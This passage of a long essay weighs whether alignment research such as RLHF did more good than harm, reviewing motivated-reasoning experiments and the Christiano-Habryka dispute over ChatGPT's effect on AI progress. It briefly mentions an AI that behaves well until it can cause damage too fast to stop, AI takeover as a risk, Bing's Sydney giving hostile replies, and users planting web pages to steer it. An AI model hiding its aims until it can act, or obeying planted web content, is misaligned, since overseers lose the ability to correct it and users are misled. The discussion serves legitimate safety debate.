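Ngo writes that colleagues made the problem worse by giving powerful people the benefit of the doubt and rarely calling an argument motivated, which let weak justifications survive. He applies this criticism to himself too, saying that closeness to money, prestige and power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. His claims about other people's motives rest partly on memory and partly on inference, and some of those people would surely dispute them. The argument about flexible scenarios is stronger because it holds even if everyone was sincere.

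### Benefits that arrive later

An alignment researcher at an AI company gets paid every month and may publish a well-received paper within a year. The world benefits when somebody uses the work to align a far more powerful system, which may be years away. Until then, no result can show that the researcher's hopes were wrong.

Sam Marks, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise very capable AI, set out such a long-range plan in a comment on Ngo's essay. Each generation of AI has to be safe enough not to take over, and useful enough to help make the next generation safe. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably tell how close a system is to taking over, so a company can keep believing the plan is working until the takeover happens. A critic's prediction can be similarly hard to check. If someone warns that a company's work will end in catastrophe but sets no date,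 a year without a catastrophe doesn't contradict the warning.

Forecasts of more distant events are also less accurate. In the Freeciv games, the models' average error on numerical questions was 4.8 times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead.

Such errors matter a great deal when the benefit and the harm are of similar size. The invented programme discussed earlier showed a net gain of 100 researcher-months when its defender put the chance that nobody else would have caused the harm at 20%. Tetlock's experts were off by 15 to 20 percentage points when they felt 85% sure. If the defender's estimate is too low by that much, the gain becomes a loss of 50 to 100 researcher-months. A critic who estimates a loss of 100 could be wrong about the sign for the same reason.

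### Rivals who respond to each other

An auditor can't detect one of Glover's spirals just by asking companies about their rivals' plans. If three companies each release a risky product because they expect the other two to, each will describe the others' plans accurately. But if all three dropped that expectation, perhaps none would release its product.

Ngo suspects that something like this happened with ChatGPT. He doesn't clearly remember how the team justified the launch, but expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. He says the people most likely to do it were other researchers who also claimed to be motivated by alignment and justified their work in the same way.

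Ngo compares such reasoning to timing a stock market bubble. An investor thinks shares are overpriced, but plans to buy while they are rising and sell just before they fall. To succeed, the investor has to predict other investors, who are trying to predict each other. Every purchase also makes the bubble bigger. Ngo grants that someone could in principle account for all this, but he doesn't trust himself, or almost anyone else in the field, to do so.

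This objection has less force if enough of the rivals never cared about safety. One commenter argued that if everyone worried about AI had stayed away from capabilities work 15 years ago, Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, Nvidia and many university researchers would have carried on anyway, though more slowly and with less focus. A critic who blames one company for starting a race therefore has to work out how much pressure that company put on its rivals and how much it was already under from them.

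### Facts that only insiders know

The claim that a rival was six months behind depends on what the rival had built but not released. Outsiders rarely know this, and even staff at a competing lab may be guessing. Ngo reports that around 2018 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, wrote but never released a long document arguing that AI would keep improving with more computing power. Anyone who relied only on published papers to estimate how soon others would have had the same idea would have missed this document.

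Some of the evidence about safety work is private too. Marks says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work involves confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models. Commenting on Ngo's essay, a former DeepMind communications and policy employee recalled that the company carefully monitored what employees said in public, and that researchers asked about the risk of human extinction learned to answer that such alarm came from science fiction. The researchers' public statements from that time are therefore weak evidence of what they believed.

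Critics get facts wrong for the same reason. Ngo's essay at first blamed Amodei for being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale, but Ngo withdrew the charge because of additional evidence. He also corrects a book by Sebastian Mallaby, which names Paul Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling at OpenAI. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, the model in question. Both mistakes were about well-known people and events, yet correcting them took information from outside the published record.

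The people best informed about a company's choices also tend to have the most at stake. If we discount everyone who holds shares or once worked there, we lose most of the first-hand accounts.

### Restraint leaves no trace

At a retreat in early 2023, the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed why language models were weak at some tasks and what might help, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group saw that the ideas would advance capabilities, so it wrote nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. Jan Kulveit, who told this story in reply to Ngo, added that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks that if the group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead it had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026.

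Outsiders can't easily verify that a researcher withheld a dangerous idea, since anybody can claim to have done so. One commenter suggested posting a cryptographic hash of each such idea, so that its author could later prove having had it. Another had considered this but found that showing you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments, which is too much effort for an idea you don't intend to pursue. Even proof that someone withheld an idea wouldn't show how much difference it made. If another laboratory published the same idea a month later, withholding it delayed publication by a month at most.

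Decisions not to act often go unnoticed, which distorts the public record. Daniel Kokotajlo is well known for integrity because he joined OpenAI, left it and then warned the public. Kulveit points out that someone with even better foresight might never have joined, and few people would have noticed. Another commenter added that people who chose not to work at a leading AI company look just like people who couldn't get a job there. Marks, who works at one, agrees that the effects of acting are easier to see than the effects of not acting, so hindsight favours those who acted.

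### Critics need a baseline too

Marks told Ngo that if he was following a policy that had made things worse, he should change it. But he wanted a more careful account of the good that alignment research had done, and named ways the present could be worse. AI systems could be doing far more damage. They might not write out their reasoning in language that people can monitor, or they might be nearly useless for tasks whose results are hard to verify, including much safety work. Ngo answered that he doesn't think anyone can reliably evaluate the counterfactuals such an account would require.

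This is consistent with his essay, in which he says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His main charge is that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. Whether someone has produced the opposite of a goal also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

Two commenters used different baselines and reached judgements that can both be true. One argued that the natural baseline is a world without any AI safety community, and that alignment is probably further along, for the level of capability AI has reached, than it would be in that world. The other agreed, but thought the community had plausibly done worse than it would have if its members had refused to do capabilities work or join the leading companies.

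A claim of benefit may be true even if nobody can verify it. A defender may, for example, correctly guess what rivals would have done if a given company had never existed. If being unverifiable made such claims false, the critics' claims of harm would be false too. But the obstacles do rule out great confidence on either side of a close case, and Ngo's critics and defenders in the comments often wrote with that confidence. One called the view that faster progress makes AI safer "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people count the good effects as counterfactual but not the bad ones. Another replied that counterfactual reasoning applies in both directions, since a laboratory that stayed out of the commercial race would still need models as capable as its rivals' to have much effect on safety.

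## How does motivated reasoning work, and are experts immune to it?

When there isn't enough evidence to settle a counterfactual claim, people rely on judgement, and their wishes can affect that judgement. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed many experiments and concluded that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach, but only if they can build a case that seems reasonable enough to persuade a dispassionate observer.

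People who reason this way feel objective. Every reason they think of may be real, but they don't notice that they would have thought of different reasons if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

### From the first search to the last

In the invented case earlier, the engineer with the job offer wants to believe that rival companies are only six months behind. Her wish could affect what she reads, how hard she tests it, what she remembers and when she decides she has read enough. Researchers have studied each of these effects separately.

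Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling validated versus being correct*, combined studies in which people chose between information that supported their views or behaviour and information that challenged them. On average, people preferred the supportive information by 0.36 standard deviations. This is equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.92, so a person would pick the supportive item about 66% of the time if the choice were otherwise even. Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people were willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

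Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 participants, on how people choose which arguments to read about gun control and affirmative action. Before choosing an argument, participants saw only the name of the group making it, such as the National Rifle Association. Although they were asked to be even-handed, the participants who knew most about politics chose like-minded sources 70% to 75% of the time.

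People may make such choices to feel reassured, not only to confirm what they already believe. In *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, a study of how people look for health information, participants facing a suggested threat to their health preferred reassuring material. This preference may even have outweighed their wish to defend their own opinion when the two conflicted, though the researchers call their conclusions tentative. An AI researcher might similarly welcome news that a project is harmless even if they had suspected otherwise.

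Once people have the evidence, they examine the unwelcome parts more critically. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda describes, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with different methods. One study concluded that executions deter crime and the other that they don't. Participants found more fault with the methods of whichever study contradicted them, complaining of small samples or missing controls. These are good reasons to doubt a study, but participants applied them according to whether they agreed with the result. After reading the same mixed evidence, the two groups disagreed more than before.

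Taber and Lodge found the same pattern with arguments. Participants rated arguments they agreed with as stronger, spent longer on those they disagreed with, and used much of the extra time to think of objections. Edwards and Smith (1996) already called it a "widely accepted notion" that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinise information. Stewart-Williams reports in *cognitive chicanery* that, more recently, Cory Clark and colleagues ran five experiments with 7,040 participants and documented a range of ways people dismiss unwelcome scientific claims.

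Wanting a particular conclusion can also affect which rule of inference a person uses. In a common psychology problem, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Participants learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cabs are, then estimate the probability that the cab was green. Most people ignore how common the cabs are. Kunda reports that people who answered as if they were the green cab company's lawyer used this information, and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. They may have looked for a rule that suited their client, or they may just have thought harder. Kunda says the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

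In an experiment by William Klein and Kunda, participants expected to play a history trivia game with a man who had just got a perfect score on some sample questions. Those who expected him to be their opponent rated his ability lower than those who expected him to be their partner. They also thought that the average student was better at the task and that luck mattered more. When they wanted to think less of his performance, they supposed that others could easily have matched it. Arguments about replaceability can involve the same reasoning. A critic who dislikes an AI company can suppose that others could easily have done its safety research, and a defender can suppose that others could easily have caused the same harm.

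Memory seems to matter less. Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. When asked for memories of their own behaviour, the introversion group produced more introverted memories and did so faster. But Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, report that a meta-analysis found only a small overall tendency to remember agreeable information better, with large differences between studies. They point out that people may have good reason to remember unwelcome evidence, because it helps them prepare an answer. People may also read such evidence for that reason, so a researcher who knows the critics' essays by heart may have studied them only to rebut them.

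Finally, motivated reasoning can affect when people stop looking for evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes an account of two experiments by Peter Ditto and David Lopez. In one, people put saliva on a test strip that supposedly detected a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result. In the other experiment, people judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information that they turned over one card at a time. Those who liked the student turned over more cards before reaching a judgment.

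The engineer could go wrong in this way without misreading anything. If the first report she finds puts rivals six months behind, she stops looking. If it puts them three years behind, she looks for a second opinion. Checking any single report is sensible, but her mistake is to do it only when the answer is three years.

### What a wish cannot do

People's existing knowledge limits how far motivated reasoning can shift their beliefs. When Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong persuaded extraverts that introversion was desirable, they rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as much more extraverted than introverts rated themselves. In the capital punishment experiment, people who had read only one study but had not yet seen a list of criticisms moved towards its conclusion, whatever they had believed before. Klein and Kunda's participants all rated the man with the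 perfect score above average, even those who were about to play against him.

People also need some information to reason their way to the conclusion they want. People who expect to date someone usually form a better opinion of them. In one experiment that Kunda describes, this didn't happen when white men expected to date a white woman and knew little more about her than her tastes in things like food and colours. Kunda attributes this to the men having too little information to build a favourable impression. Hutmacher and colleagues say that motivated reasoning seems most common when information is ambiguous. People judging what rival AI companies would have done have plenty of information, most of it ambiguous.

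A single fact can be enough to restore a belief that a bad result has weakened. In an experiment by Thomas Gilovich, fans of a losing sports team lost faith in its talent. But when someone pointed out a fluke that might have decided the game, their faith returned and they expected a rematch to go better. The same fluke hardly affected the winning team's fans. The losing fans were using a close-call counterfactual, as Tetlock's experts did when their forecasts failed. Kunda cautions that the two sets of fans probably held different beliefs about their teams to begin with.

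Motivated reasoning doesn't require an audience. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* challenges the common idea that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helped them persuade others. The essayist describes playing a computer game at ten in the evening and deciding that this turn isn't a natural stopping point, with nobody there to convince. The essayist suggests that a short-sighted part of the mind feeds excuses to a part that plans ahead. One commenter on the essay thought even this was too elaborate, and argued that people plan by searching for thoughts that seem good, so they naturally learn to avoid unpleasant ones. Neither of them offers experimental evidence, but if the example is typical, a researcher with no employer to please could still reason their way to a comfortable answer.

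### Experiments with money at stake

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes a series of experiments on whether people bend their judgement when they stand to gain from doing so. Participants all read the same papers from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000. Each was randomly assigned the role of plaintiff or defendant, predicted what a judge would award, and tried to negotiate a settlement. Accurate predictions earned a bonus, but the plaintiffs' predictions were still about $14,500 higher on average than the defendants'.

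In a further experiment, some pairs learned their roles only after reading the case. Of these, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start. This suggests that much of the bias arises while people take in the evidence. Kunda similarly reports that people who expected to have to justify their judgements were less biased, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. AI researchers, like the pairs who knew their roles from the start, usually know which side they are on before they read the evidence.

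People can also protect a comfortable belief by avoiding information that could contradict it. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In the basic version, participants could take $6 and give a stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. About 74% chose the equal split. In another version, participants saw their own payoffs but not the stranger's, and taking $6 was equally likely to hurt or help the stranger. They could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost, but 44% didn't click. When the payoffs were the same as in the basic version, only 38% chose the equal split.

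These participants didn't have to believe anything false. They could truthfully say they didn't know whether taking the $6 would hurt anyone. A laboratory that never asks how rivals used its last publication is in a similar position, although finding out takes it more effort than a click.

Experiments have also tested how the belief that someone else would do it anyway affects moral choices. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech let people choose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. Some decided alone, each about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. A significantly larger share of people took the money in groups. Their beliefs about whether their own choice would matter were a main cause of the difference.

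Those beliefs may have been reasonable. If each of the other seven members has an even chance of refusing, all seven refuse only once in 128 times, so an eighth refusal will almost certainly save no mice. The experiment therefore shows that replaceability changes what people do, but not that they reason badly about it. It also shows that this reasoning can do harm, because eight people who each conclude, perhaps correctly, that refusing is pointless will kill all eight mice, while eight people deciding alone would probably have spared some.

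Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found a limit to this excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They tested whether people are more inclined to act selfishly when an opportunity they decline would pass to another participant. They found that people were, unless a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, in which case the presence of a replacement made no difference.

The survey described earlier suggests that alignment researchers have no general norm against work with some spillover into capabilities. If Bartling and Özdemir's result applies to these researchers, the replacement excuse should sway them somewhat. But the experiments involved choices about small sums, and a researcher choosing a career has far more at stake and far longer to think.

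### Did they want it or already believe it?

Prior beliefs could also explain the results of many of these experiments, because what people believe tends to match what they want. If supporters of a policy reject a study's finding that it failed, they may be protecting the policy, or the finding may just seem unlikely given everything else they think they know. Kunda traces this objection to the 1970s. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand renewed it in 2020 for research on politically motivated reasoning, arguing that the standard designs often can't separate the two explanations.

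An invented case shows how strong the objection is. A study concludes that an AI company's rivals are far behind. Two readers agree beforehand that there is a 50% chance that the study is sound. They also agree that a sound study gets the answer right 90% of the time, while a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. They differ only in what they believed about the rivals:

| Prior chance that rivals are close | Chance that a sound study would say "far behind" | Chance that the study is sound, given that it said so |
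|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% | 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.50) = 26% |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% | 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.50) = 62% |

The first reader now thinks the study is probably flawed, and the second thinks it is probably sound. Neither has made a mistake or wanted a particular answer, but an observer who saw only their verdicts might accuse both of motivated reasoning.

The objection is weaker against a study by Kunda in which men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. Men had presumably heard much the same things about caffeine as women had, so different prior beliefs don't easily explain the result.

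Random assignment provides stronger evidence because the groups don't start with different beliefs. Babcock and Loewenstein assigned people to be plaintiffs or defendants in a case, and Klein and Kunda assigned people to play trivia with or against a particular man. In both experiments, the role gave people a reason to want a certain conclusion but no information about whether it was true.

Hutmacher and colleagues describe a more direct attempt by Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto in 2024. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, with only some of them knowing its results. Participants' beliefs and preferences both contributed to bias in these judgments. Hutmacher and colleagues add that measuring the two separately may not fully separate their effects, since someone may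 believe a policy works because they want it to. They think it plausible that bias usually comes from both.

Beliefs and interests are especially hard to separate in disputes about AI. People who join an AI company often do so partly because they already believe its work will help, and people who join a group campaigning against it often already believe the opposite. If a survey found that company staff were more impressed than outsiders by evidence of safety benefits, either their interests or their prior beliefs could explain the difference.

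A prior belief may itself be an old rationalisation. In Schwitzgebel and Ellis's newspaper example, Dana talks herself into keeping the extra change. Later she sees Julio keep extra change at a café and concludes that this must be fine too, since the cases are alike. She has no stake in Julio's money and reasons honestly about his case, but her premise came from her earlier rationalisation. The engineer could likewise take the job, keep believing the six-month figure, and three years later reason sincerely and logically from it about whether a new model will do harm.

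### Does expertise help?

Most people who do alignment research are clever and well informed, and many have read about cognitive bias, so one might reasonably expect them to resist motivated reasoning better than students in an experiment.

Intelligence alone doesn't seem to protect people much from motivated reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite a review by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, which found that the tendency to favour one's own side is largely independent of cognitive ability. Some researchers have argued that ability makes things worse. In the best-known experiment, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people a small table of numbers and asked what it meant. People who were good with numbers got it right more often than others when the table was about a skin cream, but when the same numbers were about a gun ban, they disagreed along party lines more than others did.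 Kahan and colleagues called this "motivated numeracy".

Later studies, including one by Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand in 2023 with a large sample of Americans, did not find this extra effect of numerical skill. So there is little reason to think that cleverer people are generally more biased, though this doesn't show that they are less biased. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, some studies link better scientific reasoning with less motivated reasoning, while others find that people use their abilities to rationalise. They also report that recent work has tested several personality traits and found no sign that they make a difference.

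Professional training in argument doesn't seem to help much either. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Changing the order or wording of the dilemmas affected the philosophers' verdicts as much as anyone else's. Participants then endorsed or rejected general moral principles, and the philosophers were at least as likely as the others to choose principles that made their earlier verdicts look reasonable. This shows experts finding principles, after the fact, for judgements that came partly from how the dilemmas were presented. It isn't evidence of motivated reasoning, because the philosophers had nothing to gain from any particular answer.

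Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the moral opinions of ethicists, other philosophers and other professors with how they behaved, and found a low to moderate match in all three groups. If ethicists were unusually good either at inventing justifications for what they already did or at living up to their principles, their opinions and behaviour should have matched more closely than other people's.

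Some evidence suggests that experts are prone to motivated reasoning even in their own fields. Hutmacher and colleagues cite research showing that clinical psychologists making a diagnosis also prefer information that supports their initial view. Kahan's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* reports that some researchers have found that expert scientists at least sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Kahan calls this humbling, but notes that motivated reasoning could make us see it "only in those who disagree with us".

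Caring about the truth doesn't always prevent motivated reasoning. Kunda describes an experiment in which people watched a recorded discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, presumably because they wanted to know what the person was really like. But they also liked that person more than the other two. Kunda suggests that people who fear being wrong about something they want to believe may put more effort into justifying it, and so become more biased. Alignment researchers who think the future of humanity may depend on their work fit this description unusually well, though nobody had seriously tested the suggestion when Kunda wrote.

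People cannot tell by introspection whether their own reasoning is biased. Schwitzgebel and Ellis review research on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. Someone who checks their own reasoning for bias and finds none may become more confident without becoming less biased.

Even so, people sometimes accept conclusions they would have preferred to reject. Schwitzgebel and Ellis give the example of philosophers whom Peter Singer convinced that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, which few of them presumably wanted to hear. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also think that technical questions with a definite answer leave less room for rationalisation, particularly if the person had no favourite answer beforehand. Alignment research includes many such questions, for example whether a new training method reduces a certain kind of error,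 but whether the world is better off because someone developed the method isn't one of them.

### How small biases add up

A person who is only slightly biased on each of several questions can end up far from where an unbiased person would. Schwitzgebel and Ellis make this point about philosophy, where a long argument requires many judgements of what seems plausible or relevant.

The invented programme discussed earlier shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the truth is its break-even case, 0.5 × 600 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 0, where 0.5 and 0.3 are the chances that nobody else would have produced the benefit and the cost. A defender who shifts each of the four numbers by 10% in the programme's favour gets:

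0.55 × 660 − 0.27 × 900 = +120 researcher-months

A critic who shifts each of them by 10% the other way gets:

0.45 × 540 − 0.33 × 1,100 = −120 researcher-months

Each of these estimates would look reasonable to anyone checking it, since nobody knows such quantities to within 10%. Yet the defender and the critic disagree by 240 researcher-months about a programme that makes no difference. Random errors would partly cancel out, but each person's errors all favour the conclusion that person wants.

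People also make choices before they estimate any numbers, such as which alternative world to compare with and whose opinion to trust. If they form their opinions partly by listening to colleagues who share their interests, they may adopt those colleagues' errors and mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

A commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* who had studied motivated reasoning in computational neuroscience thought alignment research might be especially prone to it. The commenter argued that people correct their sense of which ideas are good only when something proves them wrong, which seldom happens on questions such as how hard alignment is. The commenter also said that people on each side have thought about such a question for a long time, so they assume that anyone who disagrees hasn't, or is lying. Valuing the truth, the commenter thought, gives "some resistance to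 motivated reasoning, but not immunity".

The size of the effect in this field is unknown, because none of these experiments tested alignment researchers or people judging whether an AI research programme does more good than harm. An experiment similar to Babcock and Loewenstein's could randomly assign researchers to defend or attack an unfamiliar programme, then have them all read the same file on it. This would measure the short-term effect of being assigned a side, which may be a poor guide to how a career affects researchers' judgement.

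## What did the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback show?

Some alignment researchers have argued in public, with numbers, about the harm their own work may have done. One of the most detailed exchanges is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Critics replied in the comments, and he answered many of them.

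RLHF usually starts with a language model that has learned to continue text. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers earn higher scores. In supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, the language model instead learns to imitate good answers that people have written or have picked from a model's output. Much of the dispute is about how well ChatGPT would have done with imitation alone.

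### Why Christiano worked on it

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a system to act in ways that people rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He was more interested in possible remedies, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. But before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might later fail. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds.

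He argued that researchers could find out where the method failed by building it, which he trusted more than arguing about it in advance. He also said that debate and similar proposals used the same components, and that alignment researchers would gain experience of turning theory into working systems.

The main objection to RLHF was that it makes AI more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF wasn't yet important to revenue, because imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it by the time it became important. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. He also expected the overhang from avoiding RLHF to "claw back most of the benefits" of any delay.

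In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days, but he called both wild guesses.

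### An obstacle to selling chatbots

Companies had a commercial reason to want better-behaved models. When ChatGPT came out, the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that after every corporate chatbot release, the company tried to prevent offensive answers while journalists tried to provoke them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, compared ChatGPT with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that people could easily get to do terrible things. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, Nielsen wrote, newspapers would still be giving AI only brief mentions on their inside pages. Nielsen admired the honesty of Christiano's essay but thought Christiano was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems.

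The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes a related complaint from outside the field. It argues that alignment research was mostly solving the old problem of "building a product that people will pay for", while AI might cause widespread and concrete suffering.

Tay is a poor guide to a world without RLHF, because OpenAI could still have trained a much stronger language model than Tay's to imitate good answers. The comparison shows that a company needs some way to control its chatbot, but not that it needs RLHF. However, Nielsen was criticising practical alignment work in general, which arguably includes teaching a model to imitate polite and helpful answers.

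The method showed signs of commercial value before ChatGPT. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction to an OpenAI model trained this way, noted that a version with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion. It concluded that even people who cared only about capabilities should take an interest. But the larger model hadn't been trained with RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain could have come from imitation alone.

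### The $10 billion estimate

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was "very confused" that anyone could call RLHF unimportant to revenue just after ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which he saw as nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model.

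He also doubted that others would soon have done the same. He wrote that a year and a half had passed since GPT-3, and that the only other capabilities laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same staff. GPT-3 actually came out almost two and a half years before ChatGPT, which strengthens his case. However, DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. This counts against his claim about other laboratories, but Sparrow isn't independent of Christiano's circle, because one of its senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had previously led the RLHF team at OpenAI.

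Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and made it easy for anyone to use, and the public hadn't realised how good language models had become. He expected people to find out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He could understand calling the release of ChatGPT "a really destructive decision", but not crediting it with $10 billion of investment that would never otherwise have happened. Many other things had affected investment, including GPT-3 and Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI. He argued that if each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, their effects would add up to far more investment than there had been.

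He asked how much investment there was in total, and Habryka set out his guesses:

- total AI investment in 2023: $200–500 billion
- typical variation between years, at 50% of the total: $100–250 billion
- the half of that variation that depends on how products do: $50–125 billion

On these figures, $10 billion was 8% to 20% of the variation due to products, which Habryka found plausible for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was counting investment. $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of total investment, and Christiano said he was "probably happy to agree" with that.

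The agreement depended on a total that nobody had checked. Another commenter thought it was too high, and guessed that the major companies would together invest closer to $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups and other new organisations would make the total $150 billion, and ChatGPT's share about 7%.

Christiano then pointed out a mistake in their arithmetic, and correcting it helped Habryka's case. They had assumed that the sizes of the effects had to add up to 100% of the variation. For independent causes, the variances add up instead, and these are the squares of the effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². The earlier method left room for only ten. Habryka agreed that he had been thinking about the mathematics "a bit wrong". If his $50–125 billion is a standard deviation,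 $10 billion explains only 0.6% to 4% of the variance, so his estimate was less demanding than he had thought. The correction also weakened Christiano's complaint that such effects added up to too much.

Another commenter gave a different reason why credit can add up to more than 100%. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is counterfactually responsible for the whole company. Google's extra spending might similarly have required both RLHF and leaders at Google who were willing to respond.

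### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he thought powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly towards very powerful AI than most AI investment did, making each dollar three to five times as effective, though he was very unsure of this number. That alone would raise Christiano's estimate for the effect of extra investment from one or two weeks to between 3 and 10. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

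The exchange contains estimates for two different alternative histories, and it is easy to mix them up:

| What is missing from the alternative history | Who made the estimate | How much later powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models | Christiano | a few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

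Neither of them directly estimated a third scenario, in which nobody at OpenAI had developed RLHF. Habryka credited the method with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies an impact of four weeks or more.

Habryka was concerned about time, but he worried more about ChatGPT drawing in Microsoft and Google, which he considered less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and making regulation harder. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs might make the public more supportive of regulation.

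They put numbers on the harm, but neither estimated how much alignment research had gained. Even if they had agreed on the acceleration, they couldn't have worked out from it whether the programme did more good than harm.

### Comparisons with chatbots trained by imitation

The closest thing to a controlled comparison was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the first to imitate answers that people rated highly and the second with RLHF. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano cited comparisons showing real but modest differences between them, though OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models. One commenter, who used OpenAI's models most days, had noticed the biggest improvement between the untuned model and text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better.

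Some of the disagreement is about what counts as RLHF. Some researchers use the term for any training on human ratings, which would cover the training of text-davinci-002. On that definition, RLHF had already produced the big improvement, and Christiano's "alternative" was a form of the method he was assessing. On the narrower definition, which requires trial and error against a reward model, RLHF produced only the smaller improvement from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003.

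In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka treated it as a natural experiment, or unplanned comparison. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney with the next best method instead of RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, imitation had produced an "economically unviable" product, which suggested that RLHF had mattered a great deal.

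Branwen added that a model's average score on standard tests is a poor guide to how it copes with people who are trying to make it misbehave. This supports Habryka's argument, because a company worried about embarrassment cares more about the worst answers than the average ones. But Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting pages there to influence its replies. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither used RLHF.

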